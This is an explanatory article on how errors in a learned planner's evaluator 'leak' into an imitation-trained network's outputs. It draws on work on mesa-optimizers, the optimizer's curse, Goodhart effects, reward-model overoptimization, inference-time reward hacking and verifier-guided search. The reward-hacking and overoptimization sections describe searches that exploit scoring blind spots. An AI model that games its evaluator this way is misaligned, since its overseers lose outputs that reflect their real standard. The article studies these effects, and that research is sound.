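# Leakage of a planning subroutine's objective into a network's outputs

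## What does it mean for a planning subroutine's objective to leak?

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a neural network to match the answers of a chosen person or system, called the *overseer*. Developers collect questions together with the overseer's answers, then adjust the network until its own answers are similar. A network trained only this way is an *imitator*. This training doesn't specify a goal, but the network can still arrive at its answers by planning, which means generating several candidate answers internally, scoring each one, and outputting one that scores high. The network has to learn how to score candidates, and it will get some of the scoring wrong. Leakage happens when those scoring mistakes show up in the network's answers even though the overseer never made them.

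The quantity that training pushes down is the *imitation loss*. For a question x, the network assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible answer y. Write y_H for the answer that the overseer really gave. The loss is then

L = −E[log p(y_H | x)],

where E is the average over the questions in the training data. An overseer's answer to which the network gave probability one half costs about 0.69, and one to which it gave one in a hundred costs about 4.6. The formula has no term for whether the overseer's answer was any good.

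An overseer can be a human working with AI models. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed letting a human expert H consult several copies of the current model X. H breaks a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and H combines their answers into a final one. Together, H and the copies form an *amplified overseer*, which Christiano et al. write as Amplify^H(X). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the shorter Amp(M) for a human who answers with access to a model M. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists iterated amplification among the proposed mechanisms for amplified oversight. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the aim of amplified oversight is for human feedback on a superhuman output to be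 as good as the feedback of a person who, among other things, understood all the reasons behind that output.

The composite is slow, so the next step is *distillation*, which trains a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower, stronger system. Developers of small language models routinely do this with a larger model as the teacher. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) describes the standard form, in which both models read the same text and the small one learns to match the large one's prediction. Christiano and colleagues train X on the composite's answers, and the improved X then assists H in the next round. This training passes on the answers but not the human's way of splitting up the question, and they expect that the procedure X learns will generally look different from the human's.

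### The parts of a planning subroutine

A network trained only to copy an overseer's answers may learn to plan, because the overseer often got those answers by planning. David Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a flexible model trained on human decisions, with a reasonable preference for simplicity, should learn a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, including any planning. He didn't expect it to learn exactly the right process. His example is a person who plans over a limited stretch of time and an imitator that plans without that limit. Krueger was worried about dangerous AI, and Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer him on the question of human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Leakage requires only an approximate planner, and Krueger allowed that such a planner's mistakes might be relatively harmless.

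Another argument is that a training process that favours compact solutions may favour a path-finder, because a general method for finding paths can take less space to write down than every turn through one long maze (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*). Whether real networks learn path-finders for this reason is an empirical question. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports evidence suggestive of internal search in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but that network was trained by reinforcement learning, not imitation.

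Suppose a dispatcher at a delivery firm, the overseer, writes a route for each van every morning, and developers train an imitator on several years of those routes. Suppose also that the imitator has learned to plan. One part of it, the *proposer*, generates a few dozen candidate routes for the day's addresses. Another part, the *evaluator*, estimates how long each would take, and a selection step passes on the candidate with the shortest estimate. Mountain roads were rare in the training data, and the evaluator's estimates for them are too low.

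In symbols, the evaluator gives each candidate c a score v(c, x), which for the delivery firm is minus the estimated minutes. The search returns the candidate with the highest score, and the rest of the network turns that into an answer:

c* = argmax v(c, x) over the candidates c,

output = D(x, c*).

D is everything downstream of the search. It takes both the question x and c* as inputs, so it can change c* before passing it on. At one extreme, D(x, c) = c, and the network's answer is whatever won the search. At the other, D ignores c*, and a developer could delete the search without changing any answer. Amazon's deliveries fall between these extremes, with the computed tour as c* and the driver as D. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), an entry in a competition to match drivers' actual sequences of stops, reports that drivers adjust the computed tours on the fly.

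Engineers also build planners from these parts deliberately. SAILOR, the system described in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025), learns from expert demonstrations. Its base policy supplies a plan, and the system samples corrections to it. A learned model predicts where each corrected plan would lead, learned scoring models rate the predictions, and the system picks the plan with the highest estimated score. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) divides the parts slightly differently, into a world model that predicts consequences and a planner that generates, evaluates and improves candidates. For discussing leakage, it is simpler to count prediction as part of the evaluator, because errors in prediction and valuation both affect the score.

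*IMWM* (2026) shows by experiment that the options a search proposes can limit a planner even when its predictions are accurate. This limit can also protect against leakage, because an overrated mountain route does no harm if the proposer never generates it.

The *evaluator error* of a candidate is its score minus its true value u(c, x) by the overseer's standard:

e(c, x) = v(c, x) − u(c, x).

Suppose the dispatcher cares about travel time, so each route's score is its negative travel time in minutes. If the evaluator estimates 50 minutes for the road over the pass and the drive actually takes 75, the error is −50 − (−75) = +25. Search tends to select candidates with large positive errors. In the planning experiments of *CriticJEPA* (2026), more search kept improving the predicted result after the real result had stopped improving.

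### A model that is a search and a model that calls one

Much of the vocabulary for this comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score high on an objective the system represents explicitly. A trained model that fits this definition is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its *mesa-objective* is whatever criterion it uses to select between possible outputs. Because the definition depends on internal structure, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, since it keeps water in the bottle without running a search. They use "mesa-optimizer" for the network itself and warn against reading it as the name of a subsystem inside the network.

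A planning subroutine is itself a subsystem, so the fit is awkward. Alignment researchers have contrasted two designs that illustrate the problem, both built around A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* keeps a list of partial paths and always extends the one with the lowest estimated total cost, which is the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. The rule for estimating the remaining cost is called the heuristic.

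In one design, the whole model is an A* search. Its weights hold a high-level description of possible world states, a set of abstract actions, a way to predict the next state from the current state and an action, and one goal. The model converts each input into a state, runs A* from that state, and carries out the first action of the resulting plan.

In the other design, A* is a tool. The model works out a useful subgoal, writes it as a path-finding problem with a suitable heuristic, calls the search, and uses the result. The next call may have a different goal.

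When the whole model is the search, D just takes the first step of the plan, so any evaluator mistake that changes that step changes the output. Hubinger and colleagues are discussing this sort of system when they infer that the mesa-objective determines behaviour because the model computes its behaviour directly from it. That inference fails for a model that calls a search, because D can check, alter or drop the candidate the search selects before producing an output. It is also unclear what such a model's mesa-objective would be. The calling model can pose the wrong problem to a search whose evaluator is accurate, but that is a mistake about the goal rather than an error in the scoring.

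The closest concept to evaluator error in the 2019 paper is approximate alignment, where the mesa-objective matches the training objective except for errors that arise because the network has to represent the objective internally. The dispatcher's imitator has similar errors, but its training objective scores how well its answer matches the dispatcher's, whereas v scores routes. So v approximates the dispatcher's standard rather than the training objective, and the imitation loss affects v only through the network's final answers.

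The definition has another gap. In *Selection vs Control*, a 2019 post responding to the paper, Abram Demski observes that it covers processes that try out explicit options and keep the best, but leaves out processes like a heat-seeking missile, which takes a single path and corrects its course as it goes. The strongest controllers often have a search inside, as chess programs do. A network that steers without comparing options can still make many mistakes, but it has no evaluator to correct, so the idea of leakage does not apply to it.

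### The test for leakage

*Leakage* occurs when the final outputs depend on evaluator errors that the overseer's own answers do not share. One can test for it on a question where the evaluator errs by replacing its scores v with the correct values u, leaving the proposer, the selection rule and D unchanged, and running the network again. If the output moves towards the overseer's answer, the error was leaking.

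If a network outputs probabilities, we can measure "towards" exactly, as the rise in log p(y_H | x). The average rise over the overseer's questions is how much correcting the evaluator would reduce the imitation loss.

Suppose two roads lead to a village. The valley road takes 60 minutes and the pass road takes 75. The evaluator estimates the valley road's time correctly but estimates 50 minutes for the pass road, so the search returns the pass road.

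Suppose first that the dispatcher knows the pass is slow and writes down the valley road. D forwards the route the search returned, so the imitator sends the van over the pass. If we correct the evaluator, the search returns the valley road, D forwards it as before, and the output matches the dispatcher's. The original mismatch is leakage because it came from the evaluator's error.

The case is different if the dispatcher works from an old table that also lists the pass at 50 minutes, and has been sending vans over it for years. The imitator does the same. With a corrected evaluator, it would choose the valley road and save a quarter of an hour, but it would also move away from the answer it was supposed to reproduce. This mistake is an *inherited error*, which better imitation will not fix.

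In a third firm, the dispatcher again writes the valley road, the evaluator still puts the pass at 50, and the search still returns the pass. But D has learned from other routes that this dispatcher never sends a loaded van over a pass in January, so it replaces the pass with the valley road. Correcting the evaluator does not change the output, so the error is in the network but does not leak.

The outputs may also depend harmlessly on the planner's *selection criterion*, the score it selects for. On the plain, where the estimates are good, the imitator picks the fastest route because its evaluator favours fast routes, and the dispatcher picks the same one for the same reason. If the evaluator scored fuel instead of travel time, many answers would change. But the dispatcher shares the criterion and there is no error to correct, so this dependence is how the imitator gets its answers right.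 Also, not every mismatch with the overseer is a leak. If the proposer never generated the dispatcher's route, the imitator could not pick it even with perfect scores.

Movement away from the overseer usually suggests an inherited error, but it can also happen when D has been compensating for an error in the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator's times are all twenty minutes short, so the search plans every departure twenty minutes too late, and D has learned to move departures twenty minutes earlier. The vans leave on time. If only the evaluator is corrected, D still makes its adjustment and the vans leave too early. So before calling an error inherited, one also has to check that the overseer's own answer was wrong by the overseer's own standard.

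Google Maps has a real system close to the example, with an explicit planner. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) learned a reward for each road segment from about 110 million trips and used a graph search to find the route with the highest total. It counted a route as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. The system has essentially no D, because it outputs the route the search finds. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody closes, and the resulting low reward pushed the search onto a long, narrow detour. A version of the model with a separate adjustable reward for every segment learned a large positive correction on the gated stretch, which restored the route that travellers preferred. This is close to the counterfactual test, except that training made the correction instead of an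 experimenter. The faulty score was also too low, while the one in the dispatcher's imitator is too high.

The same work shows how much the dispatcher example simplifies. Worldwide, the route with the shortest predicted travel time matched the driver's actual route in 38.9 per cent of cases, and the best learned rewards raised that to 49.6 per cent. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) likewise notes that expert drivers often depart from the routes that minimise time or distance, using knowledge that is hard to put into a model. If the overseer judges routes as these drivers do, an evaluator that estimates travel time to the minute still makes errors, because it leaves out other things the overseer considers. The learned rewards also contain inherited error. The Google Maps developers concede that some of these rewards will not reflect what travellers really want, even after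 poor routes were filtered out. A score that counts only matches with travellers' routes gives credit for reproducing their mistakes.

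## Why does a search pick out its evaluator's mistakes?

An evaluator can be right on average and still overrate the candidates that win. Suppose it scores some delivery routes too high and others too low, in equal measure. An overrated route is more likely to come first, so the winning route's score tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Economists call a version of it in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it is also an instance of regression to the mean.

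The proof is short. Take n candidates with true values u₁, …, uₙ and scores that are correct on average, so that E[vᵢ] = uᵢ for each one. Let b be the candidate with the highest true value and w the candidate that wins the search. Since w has the highest score, v_w is never below v_b, and so

E[v_w] ≥ E[v_b] = u_b ≥ E[u_w].

The last step holds because no candidate's true value exceeds u_b. So on average, the winner's score is at least as high as its true value, and it is strictly higher if the errors ever put another candidate ahead of b.

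In a correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) tabulated the effect for three options whose estimates each have a standard deviation of one. When all three options are worth the same, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The excess falls to 0.54 when neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart.

The overestimate does not by itself harm an imitator, because the network outputs a route and not a score. An evaluator that scored every route ten points too high would pick the same winners. Errors do harm when they change which candidate wins, and the size of the overestimate is a poor guide to whether they do. The overestimate is largest when three options are equally good, but then no choice is worse than another. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is smaller, but 27 per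 cent of the time the search picks an option at least one standard deviation worse than the best.

Making the evaluator more accurate on average does not remove the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines research that optimizes decisions against a learned model and then uses a model to estimate the benefit. It shows that accuracy, stability and calibration do not rule out spurious gains, and neither does training the second model on held-out data.

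### When the errors are normal

Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance s², so the scores have variance 1 + s². The expected maximum of n standard normal draws, m(n), is about 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The winner, the highest-scoring of n candidates, then has an expected score of √(1 + s²)·m(n).

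Some of that score is real and some is error. True value contributes 1 part of the variance and error contributes s² parts, and with normal distributions any given score divides, on average, in the same proportion:

E[u | v] = v/(1 + s²) and E[e | v] = s²v/(1 + s²).

Putting in the winner's expected score gives

expected true value of the winner = m(n)/√(1 + s²),

expected error of the winner = s²·m(n)/√(1 + s²).

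If errors vary as much as true values do (s = 1), the winner of 100 candidates has an expected true value and an expected error of about 1.77 each. With a perfect evaluator, the winner's expected true value would be 2.51, about 0.73 higher. With 1,000 candidates and the original evaluator, the winner's expected true value and expected error both rise to about 2.29. As the search covers more candidates, the evaluator overrates the winner by more, but the winner also gets better.

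If a planner's designer knew s, multiplying every score by 1/(1 + s²) would give an unbiased estimate of the winner's value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest problem of its type to beat, using Bayes' theorem. But if s is the same for every candidate, the correction shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so the same candidate still wins. The correction can change the choice only when the evaluator is less reliable about some candidates than others. Suppose s is 0.5 for valley roads and 2 for mountain roads. A search on the raw scores would choose a mountain route that scores 3 over a valley route that scores 1, even though the mountain route's expected true value is 0.6 and the valley route's is 0.8.

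A search that accepts the first candidate that looks good has a similar problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that makes a system worse by d. The measured effect has normally distributed noise with standard deviation d, and the system accepts the change only if the measured effect is positive. When such a change is accepted, the measurement overestimates its effect by about 1.53d on average, so the harmful change appears to bring a gain of about half d.

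### When the evaluator has a rare blind spot

Now suppose that a small fraction δ of candidates falls in a blind spot, where the evaluator scores everything above all the ordinary candidates. The search picks one of these whenever the proposer generates at least one, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

If δ is 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one candidate falls in the blind spot is about 1 per cent for 100 candidates and 63 per cent for 10,000. The table below adds this blind spot to the normal errors with s = 1, on the assumption that blind-spot candidates are worth 0 on average, the same as a random candidate.

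| Candidates searched | Winner's true value, normal errors only | Chance that a blind-spot candidate wins | Winner's true value with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63% | 1.00 |

With the blind spot, the winning candidate's true value peaks when the search covers around a thousand candidates, and a search through ten thousand does worse than a search through ten.

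With normal errors, a higher score always goes with a higher expected true value. The blind spot makes this false only for the top ten-thousandth of candidates, which a small search rarely reaches.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general version for *best-of-n*, the method that draws n independent candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Rank all possible candidates by score, from r = 0 at the bottom to r = 1 at the top, and let Q(r) be the average true value at rank r. The winner's expected true value is

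V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(r)·n·rⁿ⁻¹ dr.

As n grows, the weight n·rⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near the top rank. At n = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Provably, V(n) can fall only if Q turns down somewhere, and V(n) has no more peaks and troughs than Q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) has a related result for several ways of selecting by a score. Under general conditions, as selection gets stronger, the true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once.

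A developer could easily miss an evaluator's blind spot during testing. Gui and colleagues show that changing Q only in its top fraction δ alters V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of possible true values. Tests with a hundred candidates would barely distinguish the evaluator in the table from one without the blind spot, and a rise in V(n) up to n = 100 is no evidence about n = 10,000.

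Underrating usually does less damage than overrating, because the search can take another good candidate instead. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry when developers use gradient methods to train a model for high scores. An output that scores below the model's starting average generally gains no probability, so an error in its score usually does no harm unless the output was among the best available. The gated road in Nottingham was such an exception, because its low score ruled out the route travellers preferred.

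### When large errors are not rare enough

A blind spot is an extreme case. Many evaluators could make errors of any size, and the result of the search then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a candidate scores 10. It could have a true value of 1 and an error of 9, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, which strongly favours the higher true value. If the density of errors falls like e^(−x), as in a Laplace distribution, the factor is about 2.7, and it is still 2.7 for a candidate that scores 100. If the density falls like 1/x⁴, the factor is about 1.5 at a score of 10 and 1.04 at a score of 100. An extreme score is therefore almost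 no evidence about true value when errors have heavy tails.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what happens to the expected true value of candidates that score above a threshold as the threshold rises. If errors are independent of true values and have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values do, the expected true value returns to the average for all candidates. If errors are independent of true values and have tails that fall faster than any exponential, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

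Real candidates usually have a limit to how good they can be. In that case, Gui and colleagues found that as the number of candidates grows, the winner's true value approaches the best possible value if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they are Laplace, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. That return can take many candidates. They simulated up to 512 candidates with errors from the Student-t family, whose tails follow a power law. With the heavier tails, the winner's true value peaked and then fell, but with the lightest it was still rising at 512 candidates, although it too must eventually fall.

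Selection can become counterproductive early even when a score correlates closely with true value overall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) suggests a rule of thumb based on an analysis of power-law errors. If the correlation is 0.99, selecting a smaller group than the top 14 per cent may backfire, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. In the normal example with s = 1, more search always helped, even though the correlation was only 0.71.

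These results mostly assume that errors are independent of true value. Without independence, even normally distributed errors can make a search fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard normal and the evaluator is perfect, except that it adds a normal error with variance 4 to candidates whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every true value. But the highest scores come almost entirely from candidates in that range that received large positive errors, so as selection gets stronger, the expected true value of the selected candidates goes to zero.

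Gui and colleagues also show that if normally distributed errors vary most among poor candidates, enough search can do worse than picking a candidate at random. The dispatcher's imitator may be in this position, because mountain roads are slow and the evaluator has seen few of them.

For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate how much search it takes before this becomes a problem. Suppose right answers have normal scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have a lower mean μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w. The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right answer at roughly

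n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means are 1 apart and σ_c is 1, n* is about 7 when σ_w is 1.5 and about 270,000 when σ_w is 1.2, so a modest difference in spread determines whether anyone will see the downturn.

An evaluator's errors can also systematically favour worse candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses the case where true values and errors are normally distributed, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among candidates that score above a high threshold t, the expected true value is about t(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This stays positive if true values vary more than errors. If errors vary more and favour worse candidates strongly enough, a + c becomes negative, and candidates with higher scores are then worse on average.

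Kwa and colleagues found that the language reward models they sampled appeared to have light tails, so they suspected that dependence between error and value explains why optimizing such models can still backfire. For an evaluator inside a network, one would therefore need to know which candidates have large errors, not just that most errors are small.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a *Goodhart effect* as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four kinds.

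*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. They model it with the normal errors above and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. But it isn't always mild, for example when the errors are independent and heavy-tailed.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. The measure may be a simplification that fits only the region where someone collected data, or the relationship between measure and goal may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design speed. This category includes blind spots and the case of the evaluator that learned travel times mostly on the plain and then has to score a road over a pass.

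In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, which then slow the wind. Similarly, if a delivery firm sends every van down the road with the shortest predicted travel time, the vans may cause a traffic jam there.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. In the story behind the term "cobra effect", colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

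Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so both can arise entirely inside a network. The traffic jam arises outside, after the network has produced its answer. A similar effect could arise inside the network, though, if the search edits candidates instead of just choosing among them. An evaluator might learn that routes with few turns are fast, because motorways have few turns. Editing a route to remove turns could then raise its score without saving any time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses a similar case, where a model that scores answers learns to favour long ones because informative answers tend to be long. According to the paper, the result should look much like regressional Goodhart.

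An adversarial effect inside a network would require part of the network to have its own goal. The imitation loss rewards a proposer only for helping to produce the overseer's answers, not for high scores as such.

### Sampling candidates and improving them step by step

Best-of-n is only one way to search. *Hill-climbing* starts from one candidate, tries small changes, keeps a change if the score rises, and repeats. *Gradient ascent* works on candidates made of continuous numbers, such as a network's internal activations. It calculates which small change would raise the score fastest, makes that change, and repeats.

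In best-of-n search, a limited proposer gives some protection against leakage. If it generates a candidate with probability p on each draw, that candidate wins a search of n draws with probability at most np. At n = 1,000, a candidate with a one-in-a-billion chance per draw wins with probability at most one in a million, however much the evaluator overrates it.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the expected score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. Training a model for high scores with a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour has no such bound. Kwa and colleagues show that if scores are heavy-tailed, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small penalty by very rarely producing outputs with enormous scores.

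Step-by-step search can reach candidates that the proposer would almost never generate, because small changes add up. Suppose a candidate has 1,000 possible features, each present with probability one half. Each feature makes the candidate worse by 0.01, but the evaluator mistakenly raises its score by 0.01. The best-scoring of 1,000 random candidates has about 551 of these features, so it is worse than a typical candidate by about 0.5. Hill-climbing that checks one feature at a time also uses about 1,000 evaluations, but it ends with every feature present. The result is worse than a typical candidate by 5, and random sampling would need about 2^1000 draws to find it.

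Kwa and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search of this kind for text that a reward model would score highly. The best sequence they found had a probability of roughly e^(−1340) under the chat model they used for comparison, so sampling would never have produced it. It scored only 2.24, while the chat model's own outputs averaged 0.33. In that case, searching far from typical text did not uncover an enormous error in the reward model.

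Because each change is small, a local search that runs for only a few steps stays near its starting point, which protects it if the evaluator is accurate there. Suppose a candidate is a single number z, its true value is z − z²/2, and the evaluator has learned the score v = z from examples near zero, where that score is nearly right. Gradient ascent from zero in steps of 0.1 raises the true value to 0.5 after ten steps. After twenty steps the true value is back at zero, and after forty it is −4, though the score has risen at every step. Stopping early would have kept almost all of the benefit. Limiting search as a remedy comes up again under "How can leakage be detected and reduced?".

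Whether a search finds a blind spot also depends on the scores around it. If the blind spot is a spike surrounded by low scores, hill-climbing will usually miss it, while best-of-n will find it if the proposer generates enough candidates. If the scores rise steadily towards it, hill-climbing can reach it even when the proposer would generate it too rarely for best-of-n to find.

A short search gives no protection against the evaluator's mistakes if it starts among routes the evaluator misjudges. If the dispatcher's imitator starts from the valley road and changes one street at a time, it may never reach the pass, because the first few changes only make the route longer. If it starts from the pass road, the nearby alternatives are all mountain roads, and the evaluator is inaccurate about all of them.

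## What happens in experiments when a search runs against a learned evaluator?

When researchers can observe both the search and the evaluator, they can strengthen the search and see which candidates it selects. Machine translation allows an extreme version of this experiment, because a program can find the candidate that the evaluator scores highest of all.

### Translation with a perfect search

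Training a neural translation model is imitation learning, since it raises the probability of the words that human translators chose. To produce a translation, a program searches for a text to which the model gives a high probability, so the model's log-probability serves as the evaluator. The usual method, *beam search*, builds translations one word at a time and keeps only the most probable beginnings at each step. The number it keeps is the beam size.

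Beam search often misses the translation with the highest score. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search that always finds it. Each added word lowers a translation's probability, so their program can safely drop any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one it has found. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

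| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Top-scoring translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next word each time | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the translation with the highest score was the empty string.

Suppose a good translation has 20 words and the model gives each one a probability of 0.7. The whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, the empty string is more probable. Imitation training does little to remove that 0.001, because it adds only about 0.001 to the loss on each sentence. Random sampling from such a model would return a blank about once in a thousand sentences, but exact search would return one every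 time.

Longer sentences do worse, as this arithmetic suggests. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the top-scoring translation was empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). Better models reduced the problem, but even for the strongest of the four they tried, which scored 31.7 with beam search, the top-scoring translation was empty for 25.8 per cent of sentences.

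Forbidding empty translations did not help much either. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the translations that exact search found were only slightly longer than the minimum. But when they restricted exact search to translations of the same length as the human one, it scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. So the evaluator compared translations of equal length well enough for exact search to help, and its serious mistakes were in comparing short translations with long ones.

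This bias also affects searches that aren't exhaustive. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, plots BLEU against beam size for an English–German model. BLEU peaks at a beam size of 10 and then falls because the translations become too short.

### Choosing answers with a reward model

A *reward model* is a network that scores answers after training on people's comparisons of other answers. Developers can use it for best-of-n selection, but it is expensive to ask people whether each winner is really better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, researchers at OpenAI therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose "gold" scores they treated as the true values. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons. They then had a smaller model choose among n answers and looked up the winner's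 gold score.

The gold score rose with n at first and later fell. A simple formula fitted the curves:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

Here R is the improvement in gold score over an unselected answer, and d measures how far selection moves the answers from the language model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and its predictions then matched results up to n = 60,000.

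Best-of-n is a weak search in that d grows very slowly with n, so the decline can take many candidates. If the peak came at n = 100, then by the formula the whole improvement would be gone at about 5 million candidates.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons both gave better gold scores, although below about 2,000 comparisons there was little improvement over chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the earlier work didn't find an explicit law for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. When a larger language model wrote the answers, selection improved them less because they were better to begin with. The gold score still peaked at almost the same d, so the evaluator's errors didn't show up much sooner.

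Independent normal errors like those in the previous section would have slowed the rise but not caused the fall, so the reward models must have had errors of another kind. The gold model is also a network of the same general design as the models it was judging. If they share some mistakes, the comparison won't reveal them, and human judges might have seen the decline earlier.

More recent work on best-of-n also finds that quality rises and then falls as n increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern and starts from the intuition that the reward model scores answers less accurately when they differ from its training data. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports that hedging, or relying less on high scores when choosing an answer, gave a better balance between true reward and departure from the language model's usual answers.

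### Verifiers that discard good solutions

In mathematics, an evaluator called a *verifier* can score a solution while the language model is still writing it. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested two kinds with models of 7 billion parameters. One estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and the other judges whether its steps are correct. At each step, the language model wrote eight continuations of every partial solution still in the search, and the search kept those the verifier scored highest.

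They compared this with *repeated sampling*, in which the language model writes complete solutions independently. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right. The table gives the search's advantage in percentage points for the first kind of verifier, on the MATH collection of competition problems.

| Problems | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
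|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, after training only on Levels 1 to 4 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The search helped when it could finish only one solution, but did worse than unguided sampling when both could finish 32. It fell furthest behind on hard and unfamiliar problems, where a search would be most useful.

Yu and colleagues examined the problems that the search failed to solve. In 77 to 89 per cent of them, the language model had always produced at least one partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but at some step the verifier ranked all such solutions too low and the search dropped them.

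Coverage favours repeated sampling, though, because it gives credit if any of 32 solutions is right, even if nothing has identified which one. A planner that outputs a single answer needs an evaluator to choose it, so the table doesn't show that search made a final answer worse. In a more direct test, Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidates at the first selection to as many as 256 and measured how often the verifier kept at least one that could succeed. More problems then had a candidate that could succeed, but the verifier's success rate rose only slightly, levelled off or even fell.

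### Plans that work only in the world model

A robot's planner often uses a world model to predict the results of action sequences and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to a goal, so the world model's mistakes are evaluator errors. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested several released world models by executing the current plan after every round of search.

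One planner tested was the *cross-entropy method*. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those, and repeats. On a task where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded on 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after the usual 30, and 28 per cent after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In one example, the plan after 10 rounds reached the goal. After 30 rounds, the world model still predicted success, but in the simulator the agent finished on the wrong side of the wall.

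Faulty training data explains part of this result. Some position labels for the two-room task did not match the pictures, and a world model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82 per cent. Declines were much smaller on the other tasks that Tian and colleagues studied closely, from 68 to 64 per cent on a task where a robot arm moves a cube and from 80 to 77 per cent on another navigation task.

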